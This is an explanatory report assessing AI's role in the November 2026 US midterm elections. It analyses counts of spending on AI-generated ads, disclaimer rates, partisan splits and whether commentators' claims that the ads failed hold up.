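# Assessments of the role of AI in the US midterm elections of November 2026

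## The November 2026 vote and the commentary that followed

The United States held midterm elections, which decide control of Congress for the second half of a president's four-year term, on November 3, 2026. Campaigns and their allies used artificial intelligence to make advertisements. Wright (2026), in *The First AI Slop Election Is Over. The Slop Isn’t Going Anywhere*, reported that spending on such ads passed $187 million, up from under $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. Candidates and voters also argued about AI itself, mostly in disputes over data centers, the large computing facilities that train and run AI systems. Within days of the vote, journalists and think tanks were publishing accounts of how AI had affected the election or how the election would affect AI. Their conclusions differ, partly because the writers did not all mean the same thing by "AI".

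### The result

Voters filled all 435 seats in the House of Representatives, 35 of the 100 seats in the Senate and 36 state governorships. Democrats took control of both chambers of Congress from Republicans and won the national House vote by about 14 percentage points.

Democrats now have 260 House seats and Republicans 173. The other two seats, Louisiana's 5th and 6th districts, go to runoffs on December 12 because no candidate in either reached 50 percent (Commander, 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). Democrats will therefore finish with 260 to 262 seats. They secured the 260th only on December 3, when a hand recount in southern Minnesota left the Democrat Jake Johnson 317 votes ahead of the Republican incumbent, so articles from November give slightly lower figures. *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (Lee,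 2026) reports that no party has won a House majority this large since the 1990 elections, when Democrats took 267 seats. The final Senate count is 56 to 44 for the Democrats, including two independents who sit with them.

The new Congress, the 120th, meets in January 2027. Donald Trump remains president for its full two years, which limits what the Democratic majority can do alone. Stevenson's *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* explains that most bills need 60 senators to end debate before a final vote, so Democrats would have to find four Republicans. Trump can veto any bill that passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats are 11 short of that in the Senate and 28 to 30 short in the House. They can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and block nominees without Trump's agreement,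 but any federal law on AI, including one on campaign ads, needs Republican support.

The landslide has several possible explanations besides AI. ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026), by the Associated Press reporters Jill Colvin and Lisa Mascaro, describes voters who were angry over high prices and the Iran war and worried about corruption. It does not list AI among their concerns. Anyone who credits AI with part of the Democratic victory has to show that those grievances do not fully explain it.

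Some voters decided AI-related questions directly. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that local ballots included 41 contests over data centers and that the side opposing development won 40 of them. These votes on local measures were separate from the races for Congress, though commentators often cite the two together.

### Terms

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video on request, using patterns from large collections of existing material. The Wesleyan Media Project (WMP), a university research group that tracks political advertising, counts an ad as AI-generated if it was made wholly or partly with such software. The definition covers everything from an ad with one synthetic crowd shot to an ad with no real images. The $187 million figure comes from WMP's October report.

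"AI slop" is a derogatory term for low-quality, mass-produced AI content. It does not imply that the content deceives anyone.

A deepfake is audio, an image or video made or altered with AI to show a real person saying or doing something they did not. The word usually implies enough realism that a viewer or listener could mistake the result for a genuine recording. A disclaimer here means a notice in an ad that AI was used to make it. American campaign lawyers also use "disclaimer" for the separately required line that names who paid for an ad.

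Michael Lee, the Republican majority leader of the North Carolina senate, ran an AI-generated attack ad called "Bonkers Bichler" against his Democratic challenger, Jessica Bichler, who owns a yoga studio. According to Wright, the ad caricatured Bichler as a grinning figure tied in knots like a pretzel. It carried the disclaimer "AI was definitely used to generate these silly video clips." Wright counts the ad as slop, but it was not a deepfake in the usual sense, because nobody would mistake the caricature for real footage of her.

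In the reverse case, from January 2024, thousands of voters received phone calls days before the New Hampshire primary in which an AI clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them to stay home and save their vote for November. Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, retell the episode as a warning about badly fitted laws. The call was a deepfake that could work only if it sounded like Biden, so "slop" would be the wrong complaint.

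Other ads are harder to classify. Jonathan Lockwood, a Republican who ran for Oregon's 5th congressional district, released an AI-generated video of Democratic opponents laughing before a Satanic altar and chasing children. His campaign named two real politicians in the post sharing it. The video seems to meet the literal definition of a deepfake, but few viewers can have mistaken it for real footage. Whether to count such an ad depends on whether the concern is deception, or defamation and general ugliness, and the commentary is not always clear about which.

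Wright's article refers to "AI slop ads", AI-generated ads and, near the end, "politically motivated deepfakes" for what seems to be much the same material. This makes it unclear what WMP's $187 million figure covers. It is a total for ads made wholly or partly with AI, not for slop or deepfakes alone.

No federal law specifically governs AI in political ads. By July 2026, 31 states had enacted laws on election deepfakes, according to a count that Powers Gardner and Cleland cited in an article published on election day, before any results came in.

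### AI as a tool and AI as an issue

"The AI election" has become a stock phrase with two meanings. It can refer to AI as a tool, which people used to campaign by making ads or cloning a voice. It can also refer to AI as an issue, because voters had to decide on AI policy when they considered a candidate's position on regulation or a local measure to stop a data center.

Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) uses the phrase "AI election" only to mean an election in which AI is a campaign issue. Tech Oversight, an advocacy group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, wrote the report before the vote. The report covers Democratic ads that attacked those companies and their political allies, and it counts 136 federal and gubernatorial races with such messaging. Its use of the phrase doesn't depend on how campaigns made the ads, so an ad that attacks data centers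 counts even if a human crew filmed it with ordinary cameras. Wright's use of the phrase, by contrast, covers the "Bonkers Bichler" ad, although the ad's subject was a yoga teacher.

Several of the assessments switch from one meaning to the other without acknowledgment, and Wright's is the clearest example. Most of the article is about ads. Wright observes that Republicans and their allies paid for the great majority of them, and that Republicans lost. Wright then finds it hard not to see the Democratic sweep as "a nationwide rebuttal of the AI industry" and of the idea that the industry should go unregulated. The next sentence returns to the ads, which "clearly didn't resonate", and ends with voters' refusal to live near data centers.

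Those are different claims and they need different evidence. A voter can find an AI cartoon repellent and have no opinion on how Congress should regulate AI companies. A resident who votes against a data center because of electricity bills may never have seen an AI-generated ad. The claims look like one claim because the same party was on the losing side of each. Republicans ran most of the AI-generated ads, and Wright also associates the political right with leaving the industry alone, so a Republican defeat is equally consistent with voters disliking the ads and with voters wanting regulation. It is also consistent with voters being unhappy about petrol prices.

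The two senses also appeared together on election night. *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes several victory speeches, including Sherrod Brown's in Ohio, in which he said, "I do not work for data centers." Hendrix also reports that some winners complained about deepfakes. The two complaints are compatible, but the one about deepfakes concerns how opponents campaigned and Brown's is about whose interests a senator will serve, so a count of speeches that "mentioned AI" would combine different things.

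*Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Huddleston and Gardner, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, discusses AI's role in the election itself separately from the AI questions on the ballot and AI's part in voters' decisions. It then turns to what the results mean for policy debates already under way. Because the paper separates these topics, readers can agree with it on one and disagree on another.

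### Who wrote what, and when

Six American assessments come up most often in what follows.

- **November 4:** Wright, for the technology news site Gizmodo. Wright is scathing about the ads and about the party that ran most of them.
- **November 4:** seven scholars at a free-market think tank, in R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026). They treat AI purely as a policy issue and regard most new state rules as costly red tape.
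- **November 5:** Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*, for The Intercept, a left-wing news site. Mansoor reads the vote as a defeat for data centers and for the billionaires behind them.
- **November 5:** Jenna Ruddock, for Tech Policy Press, a site on technology and democracy. An updated version followed a day later on a site run by the advocacy group Free Press, as Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot — and They Lost Everywhere*. Ruddock is critical of what the article calls Silicon Valley's "infrastructure frenzy".
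- **November 6:** Huddleston and Gardner, for Cato, from a libertarian standpoint.
- **November 9:** Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, for the socialist magazine Jacobin.

Other commentary appeared in the same week. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, written for the left-leaning New Republic, took a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district as a sign that data centers had affected the vote. Hendrix (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy*, sought the views of the heads of two advocacy groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Public Citizen, and of the policy director of the research institute Data & Society. Commentators in Israel and other countries also wrote about the elections.

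All six main pieces appeared within six days of the vote, two of them the day after. *Senate And House Races Still Uncalled After 2026 Midterms* (Williams, 2026) reported that on November 4 more than 60 House races and two Senate races still had no declared winner. Wright's article used a Los Angeles video as a main example but had to leave the city's mayoral race undecided. Publishing this early probably did little harm, because control of both chambers was already clear and no argument about AI depends on whether Democrats won 250 House seats or 260.

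The gaps in the other data are more serious. WMP had published its latest count in October, so the figure commentators had did not cover the end of the campaign, when ads are usually most frequent. Mansoor could cite an exit poll in which about three-quarters of voters told NBC News they opposed data centers in their communities, but voters can oppose data centers without basing their vote on them. To weigh AI against prices or the war, a commentator needs a survey of what drove people's votes, and an early result from such a survey came out on November 10, a day after the last of the six pieces. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said at a Newsweek event that AI had come last, at one percent. Mills reports that the respondents nevertheless put AI companies among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on.

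Nobody could have measured in the first week after the election whether the AI-generated ads changed any votes. Measuring that takes an experiment or a careful comparison of similar voters who did and did not see the ads, and researchers often wait months for the state records that show who voted. Wright, writing the day after the election, could point only to some candidates who had used AI and lost.

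## How much AI advertising there was

The AI-generated ads that WMP found account for about 3 percent of ad spending, so its figures don't support the claim that AI saturated paid political advertising. They do support a weaker claim, that such ads went from a novelty to an ordinary campaign product in about six months. Commentators were calling AI-generated ads ubiquitous months before voting began. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) described them as "everywhere" in June, and Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) described them as "flooding the airwaves" in September. The idea that AI saturated the election persisted after the campaign.

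### How WMP finds the ads

No register of AI-generated ads exists, so WMP has to hunt for them. Its fullest account of the method is in the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), a release from September 4. The search runs roughly as follows:

1. Staff follow reports that a particular ad used AI, whether from the news media or from AdImpact, a company that tracks political advertising.
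2. They search for ads that carry an AI disclaimer.
3. The project's coders, who view campaign ads to record their content, flag visuals that look AI-made and scenes in which a real person does something that never happened. The team then checks what the coders flagged.
4. For each ad on the list, WMP takes AdImpact's estimate of what the sponsor spent on running it.

The dollar total measures what sponsors paid for airtime and online placement. It gives little information about production budgets, which AI tends to shrink. It also includes the full airtime cost of an ad even if only one shot is AI-generated.

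Each of the three searches misses some AI ads. Reporters cover outrageous ads and ignore dull ones. Only 30 states require some sort of disclaimer, according to *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026), an article in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections. Coders can flag only what looks artificial. In the Wesleyan Media Project's May 28 release, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, gave the example of an easily caught ad from the Maine governor's race, which showed a Republican candidate holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back. Franz said the project misses less obvious uses.

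WMP therefore calls its figures an undercount every time it publishes them, and treating the totals as minimums seems right. The third search depends on human judgment, so a coder could mistake clumsy conventional editing for AI, but whoever checked the flag would have to make a mistake too. A competent AI-made background shot with no disclaimer, on the other hand, can pass everyone unnoticed.

### From 33 ads to 289

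WMP published four counts during the campaign. Each covers the whole election cycle up to that point, so the rows below are running totals.

| Release | Ads found | Spending on them | Ads with a disclaimer | Republican share of ads | Republican share of spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | 48% | 70% | – |
| September 4 | 164 | just under $80 million | 31% | 80% | 83% |
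| October 15 | 220 | $137 million | 27% | 81% | 88% |
| October 29 | 289 | $187 million | – | 82% | about 90% |

Part of this growth comes from better searching. In May, WMP said its AI tracking was new and its coders had only just started, so the first count relied heavily on news reports and disclaimers. Some of the ads added by September may have already been running in the spring. But AI advertising itself also grew. Of the 33 ads in the May count, 20 had first appeared since the beginning of April, and the last increase, of 69 ads and $50 million, came in about two weeks, long after the coders were used to the work.

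There is no post-election total. As of November 24, the latest release listed by the Wesleyan Media Project was from October 30 and covered government ethics as a theme in ads. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), published by Nieman Lab on November 12, still used the October figure.

The Senate figures in the October 29 release stop at October 25. If the AI count stops there too, it leaves out the last nine days of the campaign. At the pace of the preceding two weeks, those days would have added a little over $30 million and brought the total to around $220 million. This extrapolation is unreliable because part of the $50 million increase over those two weeks may come from older ads that WMP had only just identified.

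### Three cents in the dollar

The $187 million total was just under 2.7 percent of all ad spending for the cycle. The same October release, the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026), put overall spending at more than $7 billion. That is the best available figure for comparison because it comes from the same researchers on the same date and uses the same company's cost estimates.

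WMP's overall totals include cable, radio and satellite, while it described its AI search as covering broadcast television, streaming on connected TVs, and digital platforms. Cable, radio and the other smaller media made up about 14 percent of spending through early August. Excluding the same proportion from the $7 billion raises the AI share to about 3.1 percent. AdImpact's *Republicans Hold Aired Spend Advantage in Senate Battlegrounds* gives a broader total, the company's projection of $11.6 billion for political ads of every kind in the cycle, and $187 million is 1.6 percent of that.

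The share of spending that went to AI-generated ads may not have grown much in the autumn either. In May it was about 1 percent, or $19.7 million out of just under $2 billion. The nearest total for late summer is $2.98 billion through August 9 for House, Senate and governors' races, from the Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026). The September AI figure of just under $80 million was at most 2.7 percent of overall spending, because the total kept rising after August 9. The share was probably already above 2 percent in September, and it was still under 3 percent by the end of October because spending on AI-generated ads and all other spending both more than doubled in those weeks.

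A far higher estimate appeared in October, two weeks before the vote. *Political Candidates Spending An Obscene Amount of Money on AI-Generated Election Slop* (Wilkins 2026), an article on the technology site Futurism, put AI-generated ads at nearly a quarter of all spending on midterm advertising. Wilkins divided $137 million by $565 million, but the second figure was seven months out of date. The Wesleyan Media Project had published it in March as the total for House and Senate races from January 2025 through March 1, 2026. It left out governors' races, which were the most expensive category by August, at $1.31 billion. Using the August total, which was itself two months old, would have given a share of 4.6 percent.

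WMP misses a lot, but for the true share to be a quarter, it would have to have overlooked nearly $1.6 billion of AI-generated advertising, more than eight times what it found. That is very hard to believe for AI that a viewer could notice, though less far-fetched for AI that leaves no trace on screen. Greenwood cites a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants in which 83 percent of political professionals said they used AI tools at work at least weekly, up from 59 percent a year earlier. They use them to draft scripts, cut voiceovers, analyze data and write fundraising emails. If an ad counts as AI-generated because a chatbot helped polish its script, then perhaps most ads in 2026 were. "Saturated" might be a fair description of campaign offices, but it is a poor description of the commercials, which are what the complaint is usually about.

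A national average can also hide large numbers of AI-generated ads in particular places. Through October 11, WMP had found such ads in 34 states and none in the other 16. Some voters must have seen a great many and others hardly any, but WMP's national totals can't show how many people were in each group.

### What a count of paid ads leaves out

WMP measures spending, so it misses much of the campaign's AI material, which cost nothing to distribute. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes widely shared AI videos of the California candidate Spencer Pratt and his opponents, often in comic-book scenes. Fans made many of them, and Pratt reposted many on his own social media pages. A fan's video that a candidate reposts without paying to promote it adds nothing to the $187 million, however many people watch it. Gil (2026), in *$137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated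 Ads Ahead of Midterms*, reports that the campaign of Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, had posted at least 22 AI-generated ads on social media since April. Any of these that ran only as unpaid posts are also left out of the total.

WMP's count also excludes campaign text messages, emails, and conversations with chatbots, whether a campaign set up the chatbot or a voter simply asked one about the candidates. None of these is paid airtime. The omission matters most for the claim of saturation, because someone who watches many videos on social media could reasonably feel surrounded by AI political content even if very little of it appeared on television. Nobody has a total for unpaid material comparable to WMP's, so the 3 percent figure is good evidence about paid advertising but weak evidence about social media feeds.

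According to Gil, nearly half of the ads WMP had counted by mid-October showed deepfakes of real politicians, and many of those tied local candidates to national Democrats such as Hillary Clinton and Nancy Pelosi. Some campaigns were also using AI for stock footage to save money.

### Disclaimers

Only 27 percent of the 220 ads in the mid-October count carried a disclaimer that AI had helped to make them. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) and other pre-election coverage featured this figure prominently. The true rate is almost certainly lower, because WMP searches for disclaimers, among other things, and so finds labelled ads easily. An unlabelled ad is counted only if a reporter, AdImpact or a coder notices signs of AI, so most of the ads that WMP missed must be unlabelled.

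The same bias makes the apparent decline from 48 percent in May hard to interpret. Campaigns may have become less candid as the election approached, but the way ads were found also changed. The May list came mostly from news reports and disclaimer searches, and once coders began identifying ads by eye, the share of unlabelled ads was bound to rise. The percentages imply that about 51 ads carried a disclaimer in September and about 59 in mid-October, so only about eight or nine of the 56 ads added in between had one.

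Sponsors also tended to spend less on labelled ads. In the September count, 69 percent of the ads had no disclaimer, and those ads accounted for 78 percent of the spending. A missing disclaimer doesn't necessarily mean the sponsor broke the law, since 20 states had no requirement and the rules elsewhere may not cover every use of AI. When New York Democrats filed a complaint over Blakeman's unlabelled ads, for example, the campaign answered that the state's disclosure rule does not apply to satire.

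### The party split

Wright's Gizmodo article attributes 82 percent of the AI-generated ads to Republicans and their allies and equates this with $169 million. These figures are inconsistent, because $169 million is about 90 percent of $187 million. Most likely, 82 percent is the Republican share of the number of ads and $169 million is what those ads cost to run. The Republican share of spending was also higher than the share of ads in WMP's earlier counts, at 83 versus 80 percent in September and 88 versus 81 percent in mid-October. Deck's summary attributes 90 percent "of the ads" to Republican-affiliated groups, but that is almost certainly their share of the spending.

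Democrats sponsored 12 percent of the ads in the mid-October count. The rest came from independents and from groups advertising on issues, so Wilkins's split of 80 percent Republican and 20 percent Democratic is also wrong.

Republicans' lead in overall ad spending does not fully explain their dominance of AI spending. In the two weeks to October 11, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), advertisers spent $267 million on behalf of Republican Senate candidates and $196 million on behalf of Democrats. The Republican share was 58 percent, compared with 88 percent of AI spending. Gil quotes Travis Ridout, another of WMP's directors, who suggested that the gap exists because Democrats run more "reputational risk" in using a tool they want the government to regulate.

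The method may exaggerate the gap a little. If Republicans used AI for lurid attack ads and Democrats used it for unremarkable background shots, reporters and coders would find a larger share of the Republican ads. This seems unlikely to explain a ratio of nearly seven to one. Even for Republicans, AI was a small part of their advertising. If they bought half of the $7 billion in ads, $169 million would be about 5 percent of their spending.

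### Compared with 2024

Deck describes the rise from WMP's 2024 figure of under $50,000 as a more than 3,000-fold increase. The arithmetic is correct, but the increase may not reflect how much campaigns changed what they did, because WMP probably did not look for AI in 2024 the way it did in 2026. WMP introduced the tracking as "a new line of analysis" in May 2026, and it would hardly have called it new if coders had been flagging AI visuals throughout the previous election. Erika Franklin Fowler, WMP's third director, also worded the comparison carefully, referring to spending that the project had "identified".

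Other researchers also had trouble finding AI ads from 2024. CSMaP's *When it Comes to Understanding AI’s Impact on Elections*, from a research center at New York University, describes how its team searched the political ads in Meta's and Google's public archives by hand for a small gray line that marked an ad as digitally created. The team couldn't filter for these labels because they weren't in the data it could export. The resulting archive held 71 examples of AI use of all kinds, including social media posts by Donald Trump, and many of the examples had already been national news.

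The increase is still real and very large, although the multiple of 3,000 shouldn't be taken literally. If the Wesleyan Media Project missed 99 percent of the AI-generated advertising in 2024 and none in 2026, spending would have grown more than 35-fold. The project's *Trump and Harris Even in TV Ad Spots This Past Week* (2024) counted nearly $4.5 billion in television and radio advertising for the 2024 cycle. The 2024 figure of $50,000 for AI-generated advertising is about a thousandth of one percent of that total.

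### Was it the first?

Commentators have already called other votes the first AI election. Many said it of 2024 in advance because they expected a wave of fakes, and some in Israel have since said it of their own country's vote. The label was premature for 2024. *Part V*, a post-election review by the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favors new technology, concluded that the feared disruption had not happened and that AI had no widespread effect on voters' views or behavior.

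US political campaigns were using AI before 2026. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) lists several earlier cases. In 2023 Shamaine Daniels, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Pennsylvania, used a robocaller that could hold a conversation. Jason Palmer beat Joe Biden in the 2024 Democratic primary in American Samoa while campaigning heavily with AI avatars. In October 2024 two challengers to Representative Don Beyer of Virginia debated an AI avatar of Beyer after he declined to take part. The essay treats some of these as publicity stunts, "firsts that got attention", and they got attention because hardly anyone else was doing the same.

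Wright's label is narrower than "first AI election" because it refers to slop, which requires volume. There was still a local forerunner in New York's 2025 mayoral race, where, according to FiftyPlusOne, Andrew Cuomo drew wide criticism for AI-made ads about Zohran Mamdani. The claim holds up better nationally, since no earlier American election has a count close to 289 ads.

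## Gizmodo's verdict and whether the ads failed

Wright's headline is about how much slop there was, but the article also concludes that the slop didn't work. Its evidence is the defeat of the candidates the slop was meant to help. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only one of the three candidates Wright describes at length was on the ballot in November, and that one was a Republican defending a swing district in a terrible year for Republicans.

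### The argument

Wright's article is a four-minute read and doesn't set out a formal argument, but the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Campaigns used AI-generated ads on a scale never seen before.
2. Republicans and their allies paid for most of them.
3. Republicans lost heavily.
4. The ads therefore failed to resonate with voters.
5. The result was also a national rebuttal of the AI industry, and of the view that government should leave the industry unregulated.

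The facts about scale, sponsorship and the election result are correct, but it is doubtful that a party's defeat shows its ads failed.

"Resonate" is also vague. A failure to resonate could mean that viewers disliked the ads, that the ads changed hardly any votes, or that they changed too few votes to win. These don't always occur together. Many people say they hate attack ads, for example, but campaigns keep buying them because they believe the ads work. Wright's evidence is about who won, so it bears most directly on whether the ads changed enough votes to win, and only loosely on whether anyone liked them.

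Whether the ads failed also depends on what they are compared with. An AI-generated ad might win a few more votes than running no ad, and still do worse than a conventional ad in the same slot. The second comparison usually matters more to a campaign manager, because the airtime costs the same either way.

Wright's three examples aren't enough on their own to support the conclusion about regulation, because none of them was about AI. One accused Democrats of Satanism, one was about the decline of Los Angeles, and one made fun of a yoga teacher.

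Wright predicts that Republicans will keep using AI-generated propaganda but will have to get better at it. Unless a new law prohibits the ads, Wright says, they will be back in 2028, and by then the 2026 ones may look as primitive as the early AI videos of the actor Will Smith eating spaghetti.

The forecast is hard to reconcile with the idea of a national rebuttal of AI. If the ads failed because they were crude, better ones could succeed, and the result is weak evidence of how voters feel about AI. If voters objected to AI itself, polishing the ads shouldn't help much. Both could be true if the 2028 ads are so good that viewers no longer notice the AI, but Wright doesn't make that argument.

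### Three ads and three defeats

Jonathan Lockwood, the Oregon Republican whose video showed Democrats before a Satanic altar, posted it on Facebook on May 11. He warned in the post that "no one's sons or daughters are safe" under Governor Tina Kotek and Representative Janelle Bynum. Wright likens the video to Pizzagate, the 2016 conspiracy theory that leading Democrats ran a child abuse ring out of a Washington pizzeria. Wright adds that Kotek and Bynum both won re-election in November.

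They did, but neither of them beat Lockwood. He lost the Republican primary eight days after posting the video. In *Deschutes commissioner wins Republican nod for Oregon’s 5th Congressional District*, Baumhardt (2026) reported that county commissioner Patti Adair led 60.2 percent to 39.1 percent with about 71 percent of the vote counted. A later unofficial count from Right Now Oregon (2026) was almost the same, at 59.5 to 39.7.

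Only Republican primary voters had a chance to vote against Lockwood, and they chose Adair, another Republican who had supported Donald Trump for years. That result does little to support the claim that the country rejected the right or the AI industry. It could still be evidence that the video put Republicans off. But Adair had sat on the county commission since 2019, while Lockwood was a former spokesperson for Republican legislators, and an elected official often beats a former spokesperson even when there is no such video.

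We can learn even less about the video from the November result in the district. Bynum led Adair by 54 to 43.8 percent the morning after the vote, according to Madsen's *U.S. Rep. Janelle Bynum Declares Triumph in Oregon's Congressional District 5* (2026). Forecasters had expected her to win. Baumhardt noted in May that the Cook Political Report, a nonpartisan forecaster, rated the seat "likely Democratic", and by October 20, OPB's *US Rep. Bynum seeks re-election with Democrats poised for favorable midterm* (2026) gave Cook's rating as solidly Democratic.

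Wright's second example is a video that the filmmaker Charles Curran posted on X on May 5 in support of Spencer Pratt, a former reality TV star who was running for mayor of Los Angeles. Pratt appears as a Batman-like hero, and the villains are Karen Bass, Governor Gavin Newsom and Kamala Harris. Bass, the incumbent mayor, has her face painted like the Joker's, while Newsom eats cake and Harris drinks heavily. Pratt reportedly reposted the video, and by early November it had more than five million views.

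Pratt lost in the primary about a month after Curran posted it. Wright says Pratt lost to Nithya Raman, a Democratic city council member, who went on to face Bass in November. Los Angeles voters therefore chose between two Democrats in the midterms, and Pratt was not on the ballot.

The view count is weak evidence of whether the video worked. People anywhere can watch a video on X, so five million views could include very few Los Angeles voters. The video may have made Pratt a more serious candidate or made him look like a joke, and he could have lost in either case.

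Neither Pratt's defeat nor Bass's difficulties are good evidence of whether the video worked, because many other things affected both candidates. The video attacked Bass, who was narrowly behind Raman when Wright was writing, so if Pratt's defeat counts as evidence that it failed, Bass's difficulties should count as evidence that it succeeded.

"Bonkers Bichler" is the only one of the three ads whose sponsor was on the ballot in November. The sponsor, Michael Lee, was majority leader of North Carolina's state senate and was defending District 7, in the Wilmington area. Wright calls him an "incumbent Republican senator", which could easily mislead readers, especially as Utah has a US senator called Mike Lee.

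WHQR's *Sunday Edition* (2026), a newsletter from a Wilmington public radio station, dates the ad to late August. The ad opens with an AI-generated Jessica Bichler leading two other people through basic stretches. A narrator says that some liberals lean left and some "stretch all the way to woke", but that Bichler is "totally bonkers". The newsletter calls the ad both a deepfake and slop.

The ad itself became a campaign issue. The candidates clashed over it at a forum on September 3, which also covered data centers, transportation, film production subsidies and water transfers between river basins (Smelser, 2026, *N.C. Senate candidates Lee, Bichler clash over AI ad, film incentives*). Bichler was still discussing the ad in an interview on November 4, the day after winning (Smelser, 2026, *Jessica Bichler discusses Senate District 7 victory, controversial AI ad and priorities*).

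This is the best of Wright's cases, because an ad that people are still talking about ten weeks later could plausibly have affected the result, in either direction. The attention may have made Lee look nasty, or it may have made people who never saw the ad remember the word "bonkers".

### Losing with an ad and losing because of one

The ad could have helped Lee even though he lost. Bichler won by six points, 53 percent to 47 percent. If the ad improved Lee's margin by two points, he would have lost by eight without it.

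If the ad backfired and widened Lee's losing margin by four points, he would have lost by two without it, 51 to 49. The ad would have been a bad mistake, but he would have lost anyway. If the ad had no effect, he would have lost by the same six points without it.

All of these stories fit the result equally well. The margin we observe is the margin there would have been without the ad plus the ad's effect. To work out the effect, we need an independent estimate of how Lee would have done without the ad, and Wright doesn't offer one.

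The ad, a cartoon about yoga, caused Lee's defeat only if it moved the margin against him by more than six points. If it did this by making people switch sides, more than three in every hundred voters would have had to switch from Lee to Bichler because of it. That is possible, but it would be a large effect for one ad in a state senate race.

*Michael Lee's Two-Front War* (Billman 2026), published before the vote, described the seat as a swing district that Democrats repeatedly target. Lee lost it by six points in a year when Democrats won the national House vote by about 14, so he did not obviously do worse than he would have without the ad. This is only a rough guess, because local races differ from national ones and Lee was a long-time incumbent with a record of his own.

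Republicans also lost elsewhere in the Carolinas that night. Roy Cooper won North Carolina's US Senate seat for the Democrats (Quarshie, 2026, *Roy Cooper flips North Carolina Senate seat*). In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews won the seat that the late Lindsey Graham had held, a result that *Annie Andrews Flips South Carolina Senate Seat in Stunning Upset* (Lee, 2026) treats as a surprise. A swing of that size will defeat candidates whether or not they have run AI-generated ads.

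This is also a problem for Wright's national argument. If one party buys most of the AI-generated ads and loses badly, most of them will have supported losing candidates even if the ads had no effect.

An example with partly invented numbers shows how strong this pattern can be. Suppose there are 95 AI-generated ads, 82 Republican and 13 Democratic, which is WMP's split excluding other sponsors. Suppose also that each ad belongs to a separate race, Republicans win 30 percent of these races, and the ads have no effect. About 25 of the Republican ads and 9 of the Democratic ones will be on the winning side, and the other 61 will look like failures. If a journalist picks three of the Republican ads at random, there is about a one in three chance that all three sponsors lost.

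The choice to use AI may also depend on how a campaign is doing. AI makes videos cheap to produce, which appeals most to candidates with little money, who tend to lose. Candidates who are behind also have more reason to risk an outrageous ad. In both cases the candidate was already in a weak position before the ad ran, which could make AI ads look less effective than they are. The bias could run the other way for well-funded groups, which usually spend on close races.

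Wright's history of the subject includes "What if?", an AI-generated ad that the Republican National Committee released before the 2024 election. It showed a future in which migrants overwhelm the border and crime shuts down San Francisco. Republicans then won the presidency. Wright doesn't conclude that the ad resonated, though the reasoning Wright applies to 2026 would imply that it did. That conclusion would be silly, because a single ad was a tiny part of the campaign and Republicans had many other reasons for winning. The same caution should apply when the party that used AI loses.

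### Were there AI-ad sponsors who won?

Wright could have chosen from the 289 ads WMP had found, 13 percent of which were Democratic. Yet all three of Wright's main examples supported Republicans who lost, and Curran's video was a filmmaker's own social media post. Wright doesn't explain the selection. Most likely these ads were the most vivid, which is a normal reason to feature them in a news article but a poor basis for estimating how often the ads failed.

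The examples are also unusually cartoonish. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026), published on October 19, two weeks before the vote, mentioned a different set of attack ads, featuring defaced Bibles, expensive dinners and a board game with a "Death to America" card. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026), also published before the vote, described one ad from the Texas Senate race that shows the Democrat James Talarico rewriting the Book of Genesis and ends with him drawing his own crowned face in crayon on an open Bible. Dale Leal found the voice and image realistic, although the scene was absurd.

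According to the same article, the ad quotes things Talarico really said, but in an invented setting. Axios reported in June that Senate Republicans' campaign committee had made a similar ad in March, in which an AI-generated Talarico read his real social media posts. Ads like these might affect voters quite differently from one showing a yoga teacher tied in a knot. Wright's verdict covers both kinds, but the examples are closer to the yoga teacher ad.

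Primaries are a good place to look for winners who used AI in their ads, because a national swing against a party can't decide a contest between its own candidates. Texas has at least one such winner. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026), published in June, reports that Senator John Cornyn and his challenger Ken Paxton both used AI in ads during the Republican Senate primary. Paxton won the nomination. In the Democratic primary, Representative Jasmine Crockett used AI, including to make a crowd look bigger, and lost to Talarico.

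Neither Paxton's victory nor Lockwood's defeat settles whether AI-generated ads work. Paxton's main opponent was using them too. Paxton's victory does show that Republican primary voters were willing to nominate someone who used AI in ads, which is relevant to any claim that Lockwood's primary shows they weren't.

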